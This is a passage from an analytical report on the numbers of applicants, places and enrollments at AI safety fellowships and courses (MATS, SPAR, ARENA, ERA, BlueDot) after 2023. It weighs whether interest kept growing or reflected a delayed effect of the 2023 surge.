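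None of this directly changes the applicant totals, but it suggests that nobody checked the text carefully against the tables. MATS's main website confirms the number of fellows and mentors in several rounds, but its pages for summer 2025 and summer 2026 give no applicant counts.

### Why the number of places says little about interest

MATS has grown much more slowly than the demand for it. These are the rounds for which the number of fellows, the number of mentors and an acceptance rate are all available:

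| Round | Mentors | Fellows | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 7 | 31 | 33% |
| Summer 2023 | 15 | 60 | 15% |
| Summer 2025 | 57 | 98 | 4.3% of first-stage applicants; about 7% of those who completed every stage |
| Summer 2026 | 100 | 120 | 5.7% |

The summer 2023 rate is based on the 69 people MATS accepted for an initial training phase, 60 of whom went on to the research phase. For summer 2026, MATS planned for 120 fellows and made 126 offers. The rate for that summer is 5.7% based on offers and 5.4% based on planned fellows.

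The number of MATS fellows doubled between summer 2023 and summer 2026, but this didn't require more applicants. MATS already had 461 applicants in 2023, almost four for each of the 120 places it offered in summer 2026. The larger cohort therefore shows that MATS had the means to take more people, but doesn't show that more people wanted to come.

Money and the supply of good mentors limited how many fellows MATS could take in 2023. That summer, it could not afford to give every mentor as many fellows as they wanted, so it assigned places where it thought an additional fellow would be most valuable. MATS described good mentors' time as its main constraint that year, and it turned away only about two of the people who offered to mentor.

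Since then, the supply of willing mentors has grown far beyond what MATS can use. For winter 2024–25, according to *MATS Mentor Selection*, 87 prospective mentors asked for 223 fellows in total, while MATS expected to accept 80 fellows. For summer 2025, 115 people applied to mentor, and MATS ran the program with 57 mentors. For winter 2026, it accepted 27% of mentor applicants. MATS was now limited by choosing and paying for the mentors it considered best, rather than by finding willing ones.

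Kidd told Into AI Safety that MATS formed its mentor selection committee from the kind of experts whom Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, would consult. Coefficient Giving liked the system and gave MATS more money over time. The number of places therefore depends partly on a funder's confidence in MATS, which could change while the number of people who want to work on AI safety stays the same.

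The acceptance rate has a similar weakness. It falls when applications grow faster than places, as they did at MATS, but it would also fall if a program cut its places and attracted no one new. Whether the rate rose or fell from summer 2025 to summer 2026 also depends on the base. It rose from 4.3% to 5.7% as a share of everyone who submitted a first-stage form, but fell from about 7% if the 2025 base includes only people who completed every stage.

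A low acceptance rate also doesn't guarantee that those admitted care more about AI risk. In the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd argued that MATS's standards had risen with every round, citing falling acceptance rates and better measures of technical ability, including mentors' ratings. A critic replied that more competition also gives applicants more reason to appear to be what the program wants. The critic thought recent fellows might be better machine-learning researchers but understood the risks less well than the early ones. MATS later found that the average rating from mentors had changed little, staying between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from summer 2024 to winter 2026.

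Someone who took part in both summer 2023 and summer 2025 gave a more moderate account. Most of the 2025 fellows seemed very concerned about existential risk, but some seemed never to have thought much about it. This is one person's impression of people MATS had selected, and the much larger group it rejected could be more or less worried. Still, it shows that even getting into MATS, let alone applying, is an imperfect sign of concern about AI.

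## Applications and places at other fellowships

Other fellowships besides MATS also attracted more applicants after 2023. SPAR and ARENA both had record numbers in 2026, and ERA seems to have had several times as many as in 2023. But few other programs have usable applicant counts, and such counts are scarcest for policy fellowships, so a loss of interest in policy work could have gone unnoticed.

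The table gives the available figures by round. Acceptance rates are places divided by applicants, except that Pivotal estimated its own rate and SPAR's rate for fall 2025 comes from an applicant.

| Program | Round | Applicants | Places | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | Summer 2023 | 631 | 31 | 5% |
| ERA | Winter 2026 | over 3,000 (hearsay) | 30 | about 1% |
| ARENA | 4.0 | – | 33 | – |
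| ARENA | 5.0 | about 330 | 28 | 8% |
| ARENA | 6.0, September 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 10% |
| ARENA | 7.0, January 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 8% |
| ARENA | 8.0, May 2026 | 571 | 27 | 5% |
| SPAR | Fall 2025 | – | 309 | about 18% |
| SPAR | Spring 2026 | 2,400 | over 400 | about 17% |
| SPAR | Fall 2026 | 6,000 | over 500 expected | at least 8% |
| Pivotal | 2024 | – | 15 | – |
| Pivotal | 2025 | – | 38 | – |
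| Pivotal | Summer 2026 | – | about 25 | about 3% |
| Anthropic Fellows | March 2025 | – | 10–15 planned | – |
| Anthropic Fellows | All cohorts to autumn 2026 | – | over 200 | – |
| Lateral Workshop | First cohort, 2026 | over 700 | – | – |
| Generator Residency | Summer 2026 | – | 27 | – |
| Astra, LASR Labs, PIBBSS, AI Safety Camp, GovAI, IAPS, Horizon | All rounds | – | – | – |

A dash means that the figure is missing, not that applications fell. Some of the programs in the last row may have given counts in talks or annual reports.

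### SPAR

SPAR has the largest applicant numbers in the table. Student groups at UC Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford started it, and it was on its fifth round when Kairos took it over in 2024. Because SPAR is remote and unpaid, it can add places far more cheaply than a fellowship that has to house people in Berkeley or London.

SPAR offered 46 projects in spring 2025, and more than 40 of them appeared at its demo day that May. For the fall, SPAR (2025) advertised over 80 projects and expected to accept just over 200 people, but it ended up with 309, according to Kairos. The spring 2026 round had 137 projects, which SPAR described as an increase of about 50%, and SPAR said it had not lowered its standards for mentors. Kairos says SPAR has quintupled in size since the takeover, which implies roughly 100 participants a round in 2024.

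A project exists because a researcher has offered to supervise it, so the number of projects mostly measures the supply of mentors. The demand for places is harder to trace. An applicant who writes as yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, put the fall 2025 acceptance rate at about 18%. With 309 places, that implies:

309 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 1,700 applicants

Kairos (2026) then reported 2,400 applications for spring 2026 and 6,000 for fall 2026. If the estimate for fall 2025 is right, applications grew 1.4-fold from fall to spring and 2.5-fold from spring to fall, or 3.5-fold over the year. Kairos said in a job advertisement from autumn 2025 that applications had doubled with every cohort so far, so growth may have slowed that winter before speeding up again.

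One person can apply to several SPAR projects, but Kairos was probably counting people, not project applications, when it gave the figure of 2,400. *General Expression of Interest (EOI)*, a Kairos job posting from mid-2026, puts the number of participants at over 400 a round. If the 2,400 were project applications, about one in six would have succeeded. SPAR's *Advice for applying* implies much lower odds per application for fall 2025, when people who applied to one or two projects had a 13% chance of getting a place and those who applied to between six and ten had a 33% chance.

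The jump to 6,000 overstates the growth in serious candidates. Kairos says many more applications now seem to be of lower quality, and the number of good ones has risen more slowly. It published the figure while announcing a $50 million grant and advertising for staff, so it had reason to mention a number that showed demand. Even so, 3,600 of the 6,000 applications would have to be excluded as weak to bring the total back to 2,400.

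The table leaves out a figure of 1,500 applications that Kairos gave in a short forum comment, because it may not refer to SPAR. Kairos was correcting someone else's number and didn't name a program or round. The figure matches neither of SPAR's 2026 rounds. The closest SPAR round is fall 2025, whose 309 places would mean an acceptance rate of 21% with 1,500 applicants, not far from yeedrag's 18%. But the comment was not yet on Kairos's forum profile in June 2026, so Kairos probably posted it after that, when it was also running newer programs.

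### ARENA and ERA

ARENA is a five-week course in London that teaches the machine-learning skills used in technical AI safety research. It is closer to a bootcamp than to a research fellowship, but it is full-time and selective. It is the only program in the table with a clear fall in applications, which dropped by about 15%, from roughly 330 for ARENA 5.0 to roughly 280 for ARENA 6.0.

The fall didn't last. ARENA received about 370 applications for its January 2026 course and 571 for the one that began in May, even though applications were open for 19 days in the first round and only 13 in the second. In both rounds ARENA advertised mainly through the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety communication channels and its own mailing list. The mailing list was growing, but ARENA doesn't seem to have sought a new audience.

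More places can't explain the increase either. ARENA's fourth to eighth rounds had 33, 28, 27, 29 and 27 participants. Interest in ARENA would appear to have declined slightly if it were judged by cohort size.

ARENA's report on the May 2026 course mentions 30 offers in one place and 35 people selected in another. Eight of the 35 couldn't attend, which leaves the 27 who started, so 35 is probably the complete number. The acceptance rates in the table are based on participants because only that figure is available for every round. The share of applicants ARENA selected fell from about 9% in January to 6% in May.

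ERA has changed more since 2023, when it was called the Existential Risk Alliance and its summer fellowship in Cambridge covered climate change, nuclear war and biosecurity as well as AI. That year it received 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one area. It had planned for about 20 fellows but accepted 31, some of them remotely, after getting more strong applications than it expected.

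By its winter 2026 round, ERA had dropped the other subjects and advertised a program on catastrophic risks from advanced AI (ERA, 2025). A rejected applicant commented under the announcement that there were apparently over 3,000 applications for 30 places. yeedrag, who got an offer, believed that about 1% of applicants did. The two accounts agree, but they may come from the same email or rumor, and neither figure comes from ERA.

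If that is right, total applications grew almost fivefold from summer 2023 to winter 2026. Only 294 of the 2023 applications were for AI governance or technical AI safety, and the 3,000 for winter 2026 is about ten times as many. The tenfold figure probably exaggerates the growth, because some people who chose nuclear war or biosecurity in 2023 might have applied in AI if it had been the only subject on offer.

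The form may also have become easier. In 2023 ERA asked people to spend no more than two hours on it, but 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average. One applicant, yeedrag, spent two hours on the initial application in 2025. One person isn't a fair sample, but a difference that large could account for some of the new applications.

### Anthropic, Pivotal and LASR Labs

Anthropic planned a pilot fellowship cohort of 10 to 15 people for March 2025 and had not committed to running another. By autumn 2026, more than 200 fellows had taken part. Anthropic doesn't give the size of each cohort, but later ones must have been much larger than the pilot. With 15 fellows in each, passing 200 would have taken at least 14 cohorts in less than two years.

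This is the fastest growth in places of any program in the table, but as with MATS, more places are weak evidence of more interest.

Pivotal runs a nine-week research fellowship in London. According to Pivotal (2026), it has had seven cohorts and 129 alumni, about 18 per cohort, and typically accepts around 3% of applicants. It expected about 25 fellows for summer 2026, which would mean roughly 800 applicants at that rate. Under *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?*, a commenter affiliated with Pivotal wrote that the program grew from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025, though the 38 may cover more than one cohort.

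The same comment offers a rough guess that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed largely constant for about two years, because programs added places as interest grew. If that was true of Pivotal itself, its applicants must have grown about 2.5 times between 2024 and 2025, as its places did. SPAR fits the guess up to spring 2026, with a rate of 17–18% in two successive rounds. ARENA doesn't, because it kept its cohorts small while applications rose, and ERA's rate seems to have fallen sharply. SPAR's rate then roughly halved in fall 2026, even though it planned to accept at least 100 more people. Places have kept up with demand only where a program had the money and mentors to expand quickly.

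LASR Labs, where small teams in London spend 13 weeks on a research paper, seems to have stayed about the same size in its early years, with five groups in 2023 and five papers in summer 2024. It was still recruiting for January 2027, with a stipend of £15,000, up from £11,000 a year earlier. Without applicant counts, it is impossible to say whether LASR stayed at about five groups by choice or because it couldn't find enough good people.

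### Programs that started, stopped or nearly closed

Several programs are new, including Anthropic's fellowship and the Generator Residency. Kairos and the research center Constellation started the residency, which trains people to run AI safety projects and organizations. Its first 27 residents came to Berkeley in summer 2026, according to Kairos' *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*. Two of them were running Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals considering a move into the field. Jacob Brinton's *Lateral Workshop applications* reports over 700 applications for the workshop's first cohort.

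Other programs had a harder time. MATS says that former members of its team went on to "(re)found" Astra, a fellowship at Constellation, which suggests that Astra had stopped for a while. AI Safety Camp, a part-time online program, appeared to be in danger after a forum post titled "This might be the last AI Safety Camp", but it continued. yeedrag was still recommending the camp to applicants in December 2025, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* included it in a guide to programs in 2026.

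None of these programs is known to have closed for good, but a list of programs that people can apply to today leaves out those that failed (survivorship bias). Surviving programs may also not report their bad years.

The effect can be large. Suppose ten programs each have 200 applicants, 2,000 in total. A year later, five have 300 and five have 100. The total is still 2,000, but if the five shrinking programs close or don't publish their numbers, the published figures show 50% growth at every program that reports.

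ARENA's dip to 280 applications is a useful exception. ARENA gave that figure in its report on the next round, where it made the new total of 370 look better. If applications had kept falling, the organizers might have been less willing to publish the figures, and there might not have been another round to report on.

A program can also close while many people want to join it, if a funder is unimpressed by its papers. AI Safety Camp defended the quality of its research in the discussion under the post about its possible end, and explained why it didn't push participants to publish in selective journals. Even a complete list of closures would therefore be ambiguous evidence of fading interest.

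Survivorship bias probably can't reverse the overall rise in applications in 2026. SPAR alone gained 3,600 applications between its spring and fall rounds, more than the combined total of about 2,800 for MATS summer 2026 and ARENA 8.0. To cancel that gain, programs without published figures would have had to lose 3,600 applications. Small programs could have declined unnoticed, but losses that large are hard to believe.

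### Technical and policy programs

Nearly all the good counts come from technical research programs. ARENA is entirely technical, and MATS is mostly technical. SPAR and ERA take people for both technical and non-technical work but don't report recent applicant totals separately for each.

During the 2023 surge, ERA received more applications for AI governance (167) than for technical AI safety (127). No equivalent figures exist for its winter 2026 round, so the tenfold rise could have come mainly from technical applicants.

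SPAR's project lists give indirect evidence of continued interest in policy. More than 30 of the 80-odd projects in fall 2025 dealt with policy, as did about 45 of the 137 in spring 2026. The number of policy projects grew by up to half, while their share fell from a little over a third to about a third. The shares are approximate because SPAR gives some projects several labels. Policy researchers were evidently still willing to supervise newcomers, which suggests the subject had kept its appeal, but the lists don't show how many people applied.

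Applicant totals from the main policy fellowships would provide a better test. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) train policy researchers, and Horizon places fellows in Washington. All three were still options for applicants in 2026. The lack of their totals is the most important gap in the table, because interest in policy could have fallen after 2023 while technical programs filled up. Claims of growth are therefore much safer for technical research.

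Some applicants to research programs may have wanted a different kind of job. In April 2026, Kairos' *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* argued that capable people who could run programs or start organizations were applying to technical and policy fellowships because those were the recognized ways into the field, even when research didn't suit them. If so, some applicants to research fellowships wanted any route into AI safety, which would still count as interest in the field. It would also explain how the new three-day Lateral Workshop could draw more applications than ARENA.

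### More applicants per program, or more programs

The total number of applications can rise because each program attracts more people or because there are more programs. If 100 people each apply to all three available fellowships, they submit 300 applications. If three more fellowships open and the same people apply to those too, the total doubles with no new applicants. At least one applicant, yeedrag, applied to seven programs within a few months. Adding up the applicants column in the table could therefore count the same person several times.

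The figures are better evidence of growth within programs. ARENA's applications rose 73% between its fifth and eighth rounds, and SPAR's more than doubled in half a year. Both programs had already had time to become known, and they kept growing while newer programs competed with them for applicants. So either more people were applying, or the same people were submitting more applications.

The growth rate in the number of programs is less certain. The new ones are easy to name, but a fair count would need a full list from 2023, including programs that have since disappeared.

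These figures also cover a shorter period than the table's dates suggest. ARENA's and SPAR's applicant counts begin in 2025, so they can't show whether interest dipped in 2024, after the surge had passed. Only ERA has figures for both 2023 and 2026, and its later figure is secondhand. ARENA and SPAR do add evidence about the most recent year, where the MATS series is weakest. Both set records in 2026, which makes a general leveling-off in technical programs less likely.

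## Enrollment in introductory courses and student groups

If curiosity about AI safety were fading, enrollment in introductory courses should fall before fellowship applications do, because many people first study the subject in a course and courses depend on a steady supply of newcomers. BlueDot Impact later estimated that only 18 of the 342 people offered places in its early 2022 alignment course, about 5%, were already working on AI safety. Courses also accept a far larger share of applicants than fellowships do. In that BlueDot round, 76% of the 450 applicants got an offer, compared with under 6% at MATS in summer 2026.

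Taking an introductory course requires little commitment, so a rise in enrollment would be weak evidence of deep concern, though a fall would be good evidence of fading curiosity. The newcomers also aren't a cross-section of the public. Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that 60% of the people BlueDot accepted for its March 2024 course came on someone's recommendation. About 20% had heard of it through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long worried about AI, and 15% through 80,000 Hours.

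### How many people BlueDot has trained

In its own history, BlueDot Impact lists 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023, 3,500 in 2024 and over 10,000 in 2026. It doesn't say which of these are yearly figures and which are running totals.

BlueDot Impact elsewhere gives 10,000 as the number of people it has trained since 2022, so that figure is a running total. The 900 is almost certainly for 2023 alone, since BlueDot told potential donors in mid-2024 that it had trained 800 people in 2023. The other 100 may be the medical and biology professionals who took a pilot course on pandemics.

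The 3,500 could be either. Two job advertisements help to narrow it down. BlueDot Impact's *Tech Lead*, from September 2025, gives a total of over 5,000 people since 2022, and BlueDot Impact's *Community & Operations Generalist*, apparently from a few months later, gives over 6,000. Taking 6,000 as the total at the end of 2025, the number of people trained each year would be:

| Meaning of the 3,500 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, part of the year |
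|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People trained in 2024 alone | 400 | 900 | 3,500 | about 1,200 | about 4,000 |
| Total since 2022 | 400 | 900 | 2,200 | about 2,500 | about 4,000 |

If BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024 alone, enrollment almost quadrupled that year and then fell by about two-thirds in 2025, the kind of drop you would expect from habituation. If 3,500 is instead a running total, enrollment grew 2.4-fold in 2024, about 14% in 2025 and about 60% in 2026.

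The running total seems more likely. BlueDot says its monthly courses began in 2025, so a steep fall that year would be surprising, and the next number in the same list is also a running total. But some evidence supports the other reading. BlueDot expected to train about 3,000 people in 2024, and its posts mention seven rounds between March and October. At 400 students a round, the size it quoted to donors, those rounds would have trained 2,800 people, about halfway between the two readings.

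Either way, BlueDot's 2025 total seems to have fallen well short of the 5,000 people it forecast in mid-2024. The forecast depended on raising money and hiring more facilitators, so missing it doesn't show that too few people applied.

These estimates also assume that BlueDot kept its totals up to date, which is doubtful. In March 2024, BlueDot reported that over 2,000 people had graduated from its AI safety courses since 2022. Its history gives only 1,300 participants for 2022 and 2023 combined, which is too few even if all of them finished. The history's figure of 400 for 2022 may leave out other courses that year, or the 2,000 may include people who started in early 2024. *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist*, a BlueDot advertisement for a job starting in January 2025, still put the number of graduates at over 2,000, so BlueDot may not revise the number often. If the 6,000 figure was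 also out of date, more people took courses in 2025, and fewer in 2026, than the table shows.

### How the number of places grew

A shortage of places limited BlueDot's enrollment for years. Each discussion group needs a facilitator, and in 2022 BlueDot could not recruit enough facilitators to meet demand. According to Jones, the number of facilitators still limited the March 2024 course.

BlueDot has since hired people to run five to ten groups each and automated much of the administration. Running a course's logistics took one person three months of full-time work in 2022, but about a fifth of one person's time by 2024. An AI tool later cut the work of reviewing 1,000 applications from ten days to two.

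The courses also became more frequent. At the start of 2023, BlueDot launched one every four or five months. By the end of the year, it could launch one every month with the same number of staff. Going from every four months to every month quadruples the number of courses, which is enough to raise enrollment from 900 to 3,500 without making any course larger.

People still had to fill those places, but enrollment can rise while demand falls. Suppose a course fills 400 places from 1,100 applicants one year and 500 places from 550 applicants the next. Enrollment has risen by 25%, although the number of applicants has halved.

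Participants also commit less time than before. BlueDot Impact's course from February to April 2023 took around four hours a week, or about 48 hours, for eight weeks of reading and discussion and a four-week project. By February 2025, BlueDot was running a five-day course every week, advertised as AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*. Another of its five-day courses had 20 places a round.

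If 900 people took 48-hour courses in 2023 and 4,000 took 25-hour courses like *AGI Strategy* in 2026, the number of participants rose 4.4-fold but total course hours rose only 2.3-fold. Some of the newer participants might not have signed up for a 12-week course.

BlueDot also has a two-hour course that people take alone, which it hoped would reach about 100,000 people a year by 2027. That course shouldn't have inflated the 10,000 total, which BlueDot describes as people who took its group courses.

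### Applications and advertising

Applications would be a better measure of demand than enrollment, but BlueDot and its predecessor have published them for only a few rounds:

| Round | Applications | Places offered |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2021 | 258 | 168 |
| Early 2022, alignment | 450 | 342 |
| August 2024, governance | over 1,100 | – |

EA Cambridge, the effective altruism group from which BlueDot grew, ran the 2021 course. Its organizer had expected about 50 applications and suggested that pandemic lockdowns had made people more interested in online programs. Applications rose by about three-quarters in the next round, before ChatGPT was released. By August 2024, a single round attracted more than twice as many as that, even though people had many more rounds to choose from. However, the courses covered different subjects, and none of the figures is recent enough to show whether applications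 fell after 2024.

Advertising explains some of the growth. At the start of 2023, BlueDot Impact did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. It bought LinkedIn advertisements for the March 2024 alignment course and tried five platforms for the June round. In August, it ran its first paid campaign for the governance course, which brought in about 15% of the people it accepted. Advertising probably produced a larger share of applications than of acceptances, because the people it attracts are often less suitable. In March, BlueDot accepted only 14% of applicants who came through LinkedIn advertisements, and none of them were among the strongest participants.

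An organization with enough money can raise its applicant count by spending more on recruitment. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, put the cost of an application through LinkedIn at about £76, so another 100 would have cost about £7,600 at the same rate.

BlueDot's website traffic also grew for reasons that may have had little to do with the news. Traffic from Google was stable for about a year before BlueDot improved the site in early 2024, even during much of the 2023 surge in attention to AI risk. Clicks then rose by 174%. Jones thought the new site was probably responsible, but noted that BlueDot was also running more courses and that interest in AI safety was growing generally.

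BlueDot Impact's *Top Mistakes in AI Alignment Course Applications* found that 35% of applicants rejected in June 2024 had misunderstood what the course was for. It gives the invented example of an engineer who builds recommendation systems for clothing brands and wants to make them reliable and fair. The course was about preventing catastrophes, so an application like this shows interest in AI but not necessarily in catastrophic risks.

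The only hint of more recent demand comes from Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, a recruiter's advertisement that mentions over 100 applications a day. At that rate, there would be more than 36,000 a year. But the recruiter was trying to make the job sound important, and 100 may describe a busy day rather than a typical one.

### Whether participants finish

Participants pay nothing, so those who lose interest during a course can stop coming. In summer 2021, about 71% of participants attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. In the 2024 alignment courses, 71% attended the eighth session in the March course and 67% in the June course. These measures aren't quite the same, but they show no sign of a collapse in attendance. Jones thought the small dip in June might have occurred because the course was made a week longer.

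The share of participants who submitted a project rose much more, from 17% in February 2023 to 36% in March 2024 and 50% in June 2024. For the June round, BlueDot kept people in the same groups during the project, gave them templates and checked their progress more often. Better teaching therefore probably explains much of the rise, which can't by itself show that people had become keener.

Attendance also depends on whom a course admits. In March 2024, professionals attended 7.6 sessions on average, undergraduates 5.9 and high school students 4.5. BlueDot favored professionals when choosing participants and decided not to advertise to university students for the June round. A course can raise its average attendance this way even if nobody's interest has changed.

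AI Safety Collab, which helps local groups run a shared introductory course, shows a clearer decline. When recruiting organizers for summer 2025, it reported a completion rate of 63% for previous rounds. Before the winter 2026 round, it reported 54% for recent ones. By then it had shortened the course from eight weeks to an orientation week and four weeks of discussion.

Either fading interest or rapid growth could explain the lower completion rate. CeSIA, a French organization that produces an AI safety textbook, reported that the program had over 300 students in the second quarter of 2025 and was expanding to more than 1,000. A larger intake may include more people who were only mildly interested. Earlier courses of this kind also had completion rates near half. AIS Collab Germany reported that about half its participants stayed engaged throughout its rounds in winter 2023 and summer 2024.

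### Student and local groups

BlueDot's totals probably leave out many students who take its courses through university groups. In March 2024 it estimated that over 100 local groups worldwide were using its curricula, without much encouragement from BlueDot. A few months later it put the number of student groups at roughly 100, including ones at Cambridge, Harvard, Oxford and Stanford.

Nobody seems to have published membership counts for these groups over time. BlueDot Impact planned to give the groups access to its course platform in 2025, which would have let it see who was taking part. But in its 2026 guidance for local courses, it told groups that it could not host the software for them. The number of groups is a poor measure of membership, since a group can lose half its members and still meet every week.

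The best evidence of growth comes from Pathfinder, the program through which Kairos funds and mentors students who run AI safety groups. Kairos reported in 2026 that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to over 100. Some of that growth came from a merger in July 2025, when Kairos took over financial support for AI safety organizers from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and combined it with its own mentoring program. A student already funded by Open Philanthropy could then join Pathfinder and add to its numbers without being new to AI safety.

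Growth after the merger is more informative. Kairos's *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale* reports 65 organizers at 51 universities in 11 countries for fall 2025. The number of organizers passed 100 in 2026, an increase of more than half within about a year. At least some students were still willing to run a group, which takes far more effort than attending one. But some of the increase may be due to Kairos expanding its support, and the number of groups may have grown more slowly, since one university can have several organizers.

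Many interested students still have no group to join. According to the AI Safety Seeding Initiative, a project that Kairos funds to help students start groups, only 37 of the top 100 US universities had one in 2026. The top-30 universities without a group had some 200,000 students in total. The initiative attributes the gap to a shortage of founders, which it explains by the time a group takes to start and the prospect of becoming "the AI safety person" on campus. It now looks for capable students who haven't considered starting a group and offers to do some of the early organizing for them. If this works, the number of groups will rise even if students' interest in AI safety hasn't grown.

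## New interest or a delayed effect of 2023

Someone who first took AI risk seriously when GPT-4 came out had little chance of joining MATS that summer. Applications closed on May 7, 2023, 54 days after the release, which was too short a time to finish BlueDot's 12-week alignment course. By the autumn, MATS (2023) described its ideal applicant as someone who knew the field about as well as a graduate of that course and had technical research experience, generally at a postgraduate level. A physicist with a doctorate might meet that standard in months, while a first-year student could need four years or more.

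Some delay is therefore certain, but it matters how much of the later growth it explains. If most people who applied in 2025 and 2026 had become interested in 2023, the rising counts would be a delayed effect of a surge in interest that had already ended.

### One surge spread over several years

Suppose everyone who would ever apply became interested in 2023, and 20% of them applied that year, 50% in 2024 and 30% in 2025. Applications would peak in 2024 and end after 2025. These percentages are invented. If the 461 people who applied to MATS in summer 2023 were the first 20%, the whole group would be 461 ÷ 0.2 = 2,305 people. The table compares this with a second invented case, in which another 2,305 people become interested every year and take just as long to apply.

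| Summer round | Interest arises only in 2023 | Equal new interest every year | Published applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 461 | 461 | 461 |
| 2024 | 1,153 | 1,614 | 1,184 |
| 2025 | 692 | 2,305 | 1,454 |
| 2026 | 0 | 2,305 | 2,210 |

A single surge of interest in 2023 fits the 2024 applications almost perfectly. People who had decided to apply a year earlier could have produced all of that year's increase, the largest proportional jump in the MATS series, so the jump alone is not strong evidence that interest was still growing. The surge does not explain the later applications. Twice as many people applied in 2025 as it predicts, and the record round came in a year when, if it were the only cause, nobody should have been left to apply.

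In the second case, applications rise fivefold even though the number of newly interested people stays the same. They rise because each round also includes people from earlier years, until the backlog reaches its full size. So the record in 2026 is good evidence that new people were still becoming interested, but it doesn't show that their number was growing each year.

Without real data on how long people wait before applying, the totals can't show how many people became newly interested each year. With the invented 20/50/30 delays, the published figures imply about 160 newly interested people in 2024 and 3,400 in 2025, which would mean that interest nearly vanished and then came back stronger than before. But if the delays change slightly, so that 25% of people apply in the first year and 45% in the second, the figure for 2024 becomes about 1,400, which would be only a modest dip.

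A single surge of interest in 2023 could explain applications in all four summers if people waited longer to apply. Of the people who became interested in 2023, 9% would have had to apply that year, 22% in 2024, 27% in 2025 and 42% in 2026. Waiting three years would then be more common than waiting one or two, which is hard to believe of the whole pool because MATS accepts people who are still at university.

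A delayed effect is easier to believe if MATS counted applicants more narrowly before 2026. With the rough first-stage estimates for earlier summers, the shares would be 10%, 26%, 32% and 31%, a broad peak after two or three years. Some people take even longer. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes how Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence*, a book on the dangers of advanced AI, in his first week at university in 2015. He started AI safety research on the side in 2022, after a master's and part of a doctorate in machine learning.

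Two other figures are evidence against a single surge. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 in its spring 2026 round to 6,000 in its fall round. If people who became interested in 2023 were preparing slowly, they should have applied gradually, and it's hard to see why so many would have become ready in the same six months. At MATS, 1,633 of the summer 2026 applicants were applying for the first time and 567 had applied before, according to MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* The first-timers alone outnumber the published total for any earlier round, so the record didn't depend on people from 2023 reapplying. The first-timers may still have been interested for years before they applied.

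### Application windows and model releases

If new models were still drawing people in, applications might grow more in windows that followed big advances. The table lists the model releases closest to each MATS application window. The last two columns compare each round with the same season a year earlier. The record score is the highest on Epoch AI's index when the window closed.

| Round | Applications open | Nearby releases | Rise in record score | Change in applicants |
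|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | April 8 – May 7, 2023 | GPT-4, 25 days before opening | – | – |
| Winter 2023–24 | October 20 – November 17, 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, during the window | – | – |
| Summer 2024 | Until April 7, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus, about five weeks before closing | about 1 | +157% |
| Winter 2024–25 | September 11 – October 6, 2024 | o1-mini, one day after opening | about 11 | +105% |
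| Summer 2025 | March 19 – April 18, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, during the window | about 20 | +23% |
| Winter 2026 | Late August – October 2, 2025 | GPT-5, about three weeks before opening | about 13 | +48% |
| Summer 2026 | December 16, 2025 – January 18, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, five days before opening | about 8 | +52% |

Most of the dates come from announcements of individual rounds, such as MATS (2024) and MATS (2025). The summer 2024 deadline, which MATS had extended by two weeks, comes from its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). The late August date is when MATS expected to open most winter 2026 applications, according to *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*.

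Applications grew fastest when AI had barely advanced. The record score rose by about a point between the summer 2023 and summer 2024 application windows, so the 2024 jump in applications is very unlikely to have been a response to a dramatic new ability. This is the best evidence in the series for a delayed effect. Growth was slowest in summer 2025, even though two record-setting models came out while applications were open. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which humans lose control of AI progress, also came out during that window, on April 3.

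The rank correlation between the last two columns is −0.9, on a scale where 1 means two lists have the same order and −1 means they have opposite orders. A simple explanation is that MATS grew fastest while it was small and AI progress sped up later, so the two trends would run in opposite directions even if neither affected the other. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that better models put applicants off.

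Five comparisons are too few to separate these explanations. If the order were random, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would occur about one time in 12. The result also depends heavily on single entries. If applications were flat from summer 2025 to summer 2026, as they may have been, the correlation shrinks to −0.4. There is also almost no baseline. The only earlier round with even a rough applicant count is summer 2022. SERI (2022), the Stanford group then running the program, took applications for that round until May 22, six months before ChatGPT's release.

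The first two application windows give a little evidence on whether GPT-4 caused a brief spike. If it had, applications should have dropped sharply by the autumn. They fell by 7%, compared with falls of 26% and 11% between summer and winter in the next two years. The fall was this small even though the pay got worse. MATS had historically paid $6,000 for the training phase and $16,000 for the research phase, but in winter 2023–24 it offered $12,000 in total for both. Either interest lasted for those six months, or people who had needed time to prepare replaced those who lost interest.

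The o1 release looks like a better test, because it was the largest single advance since GPT-4 and came one day after the winter 2024–25 application window opened. But some of that round's applicants may have applied before the release, since MATS (2024) also took early applications, due August 1.

Daily submission counts would be far more useful than totals. MATS could check whether more people started an application in the week after a model release than in the week before. It would have to allow for the rush before a deadline, since o3 came out two days before applications closed for summer 2025. Comparing those two days with the last two days of other rounds would mostly correct for this.

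### When and why entrants became interested

Asking people is the simplest way to find out when they became interested. In 2023, Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks what had most influenced their careers. Each could name up to four influences, with no list to choose from. Asya reports that 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 11% named the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk. No AI model was among the common answers.

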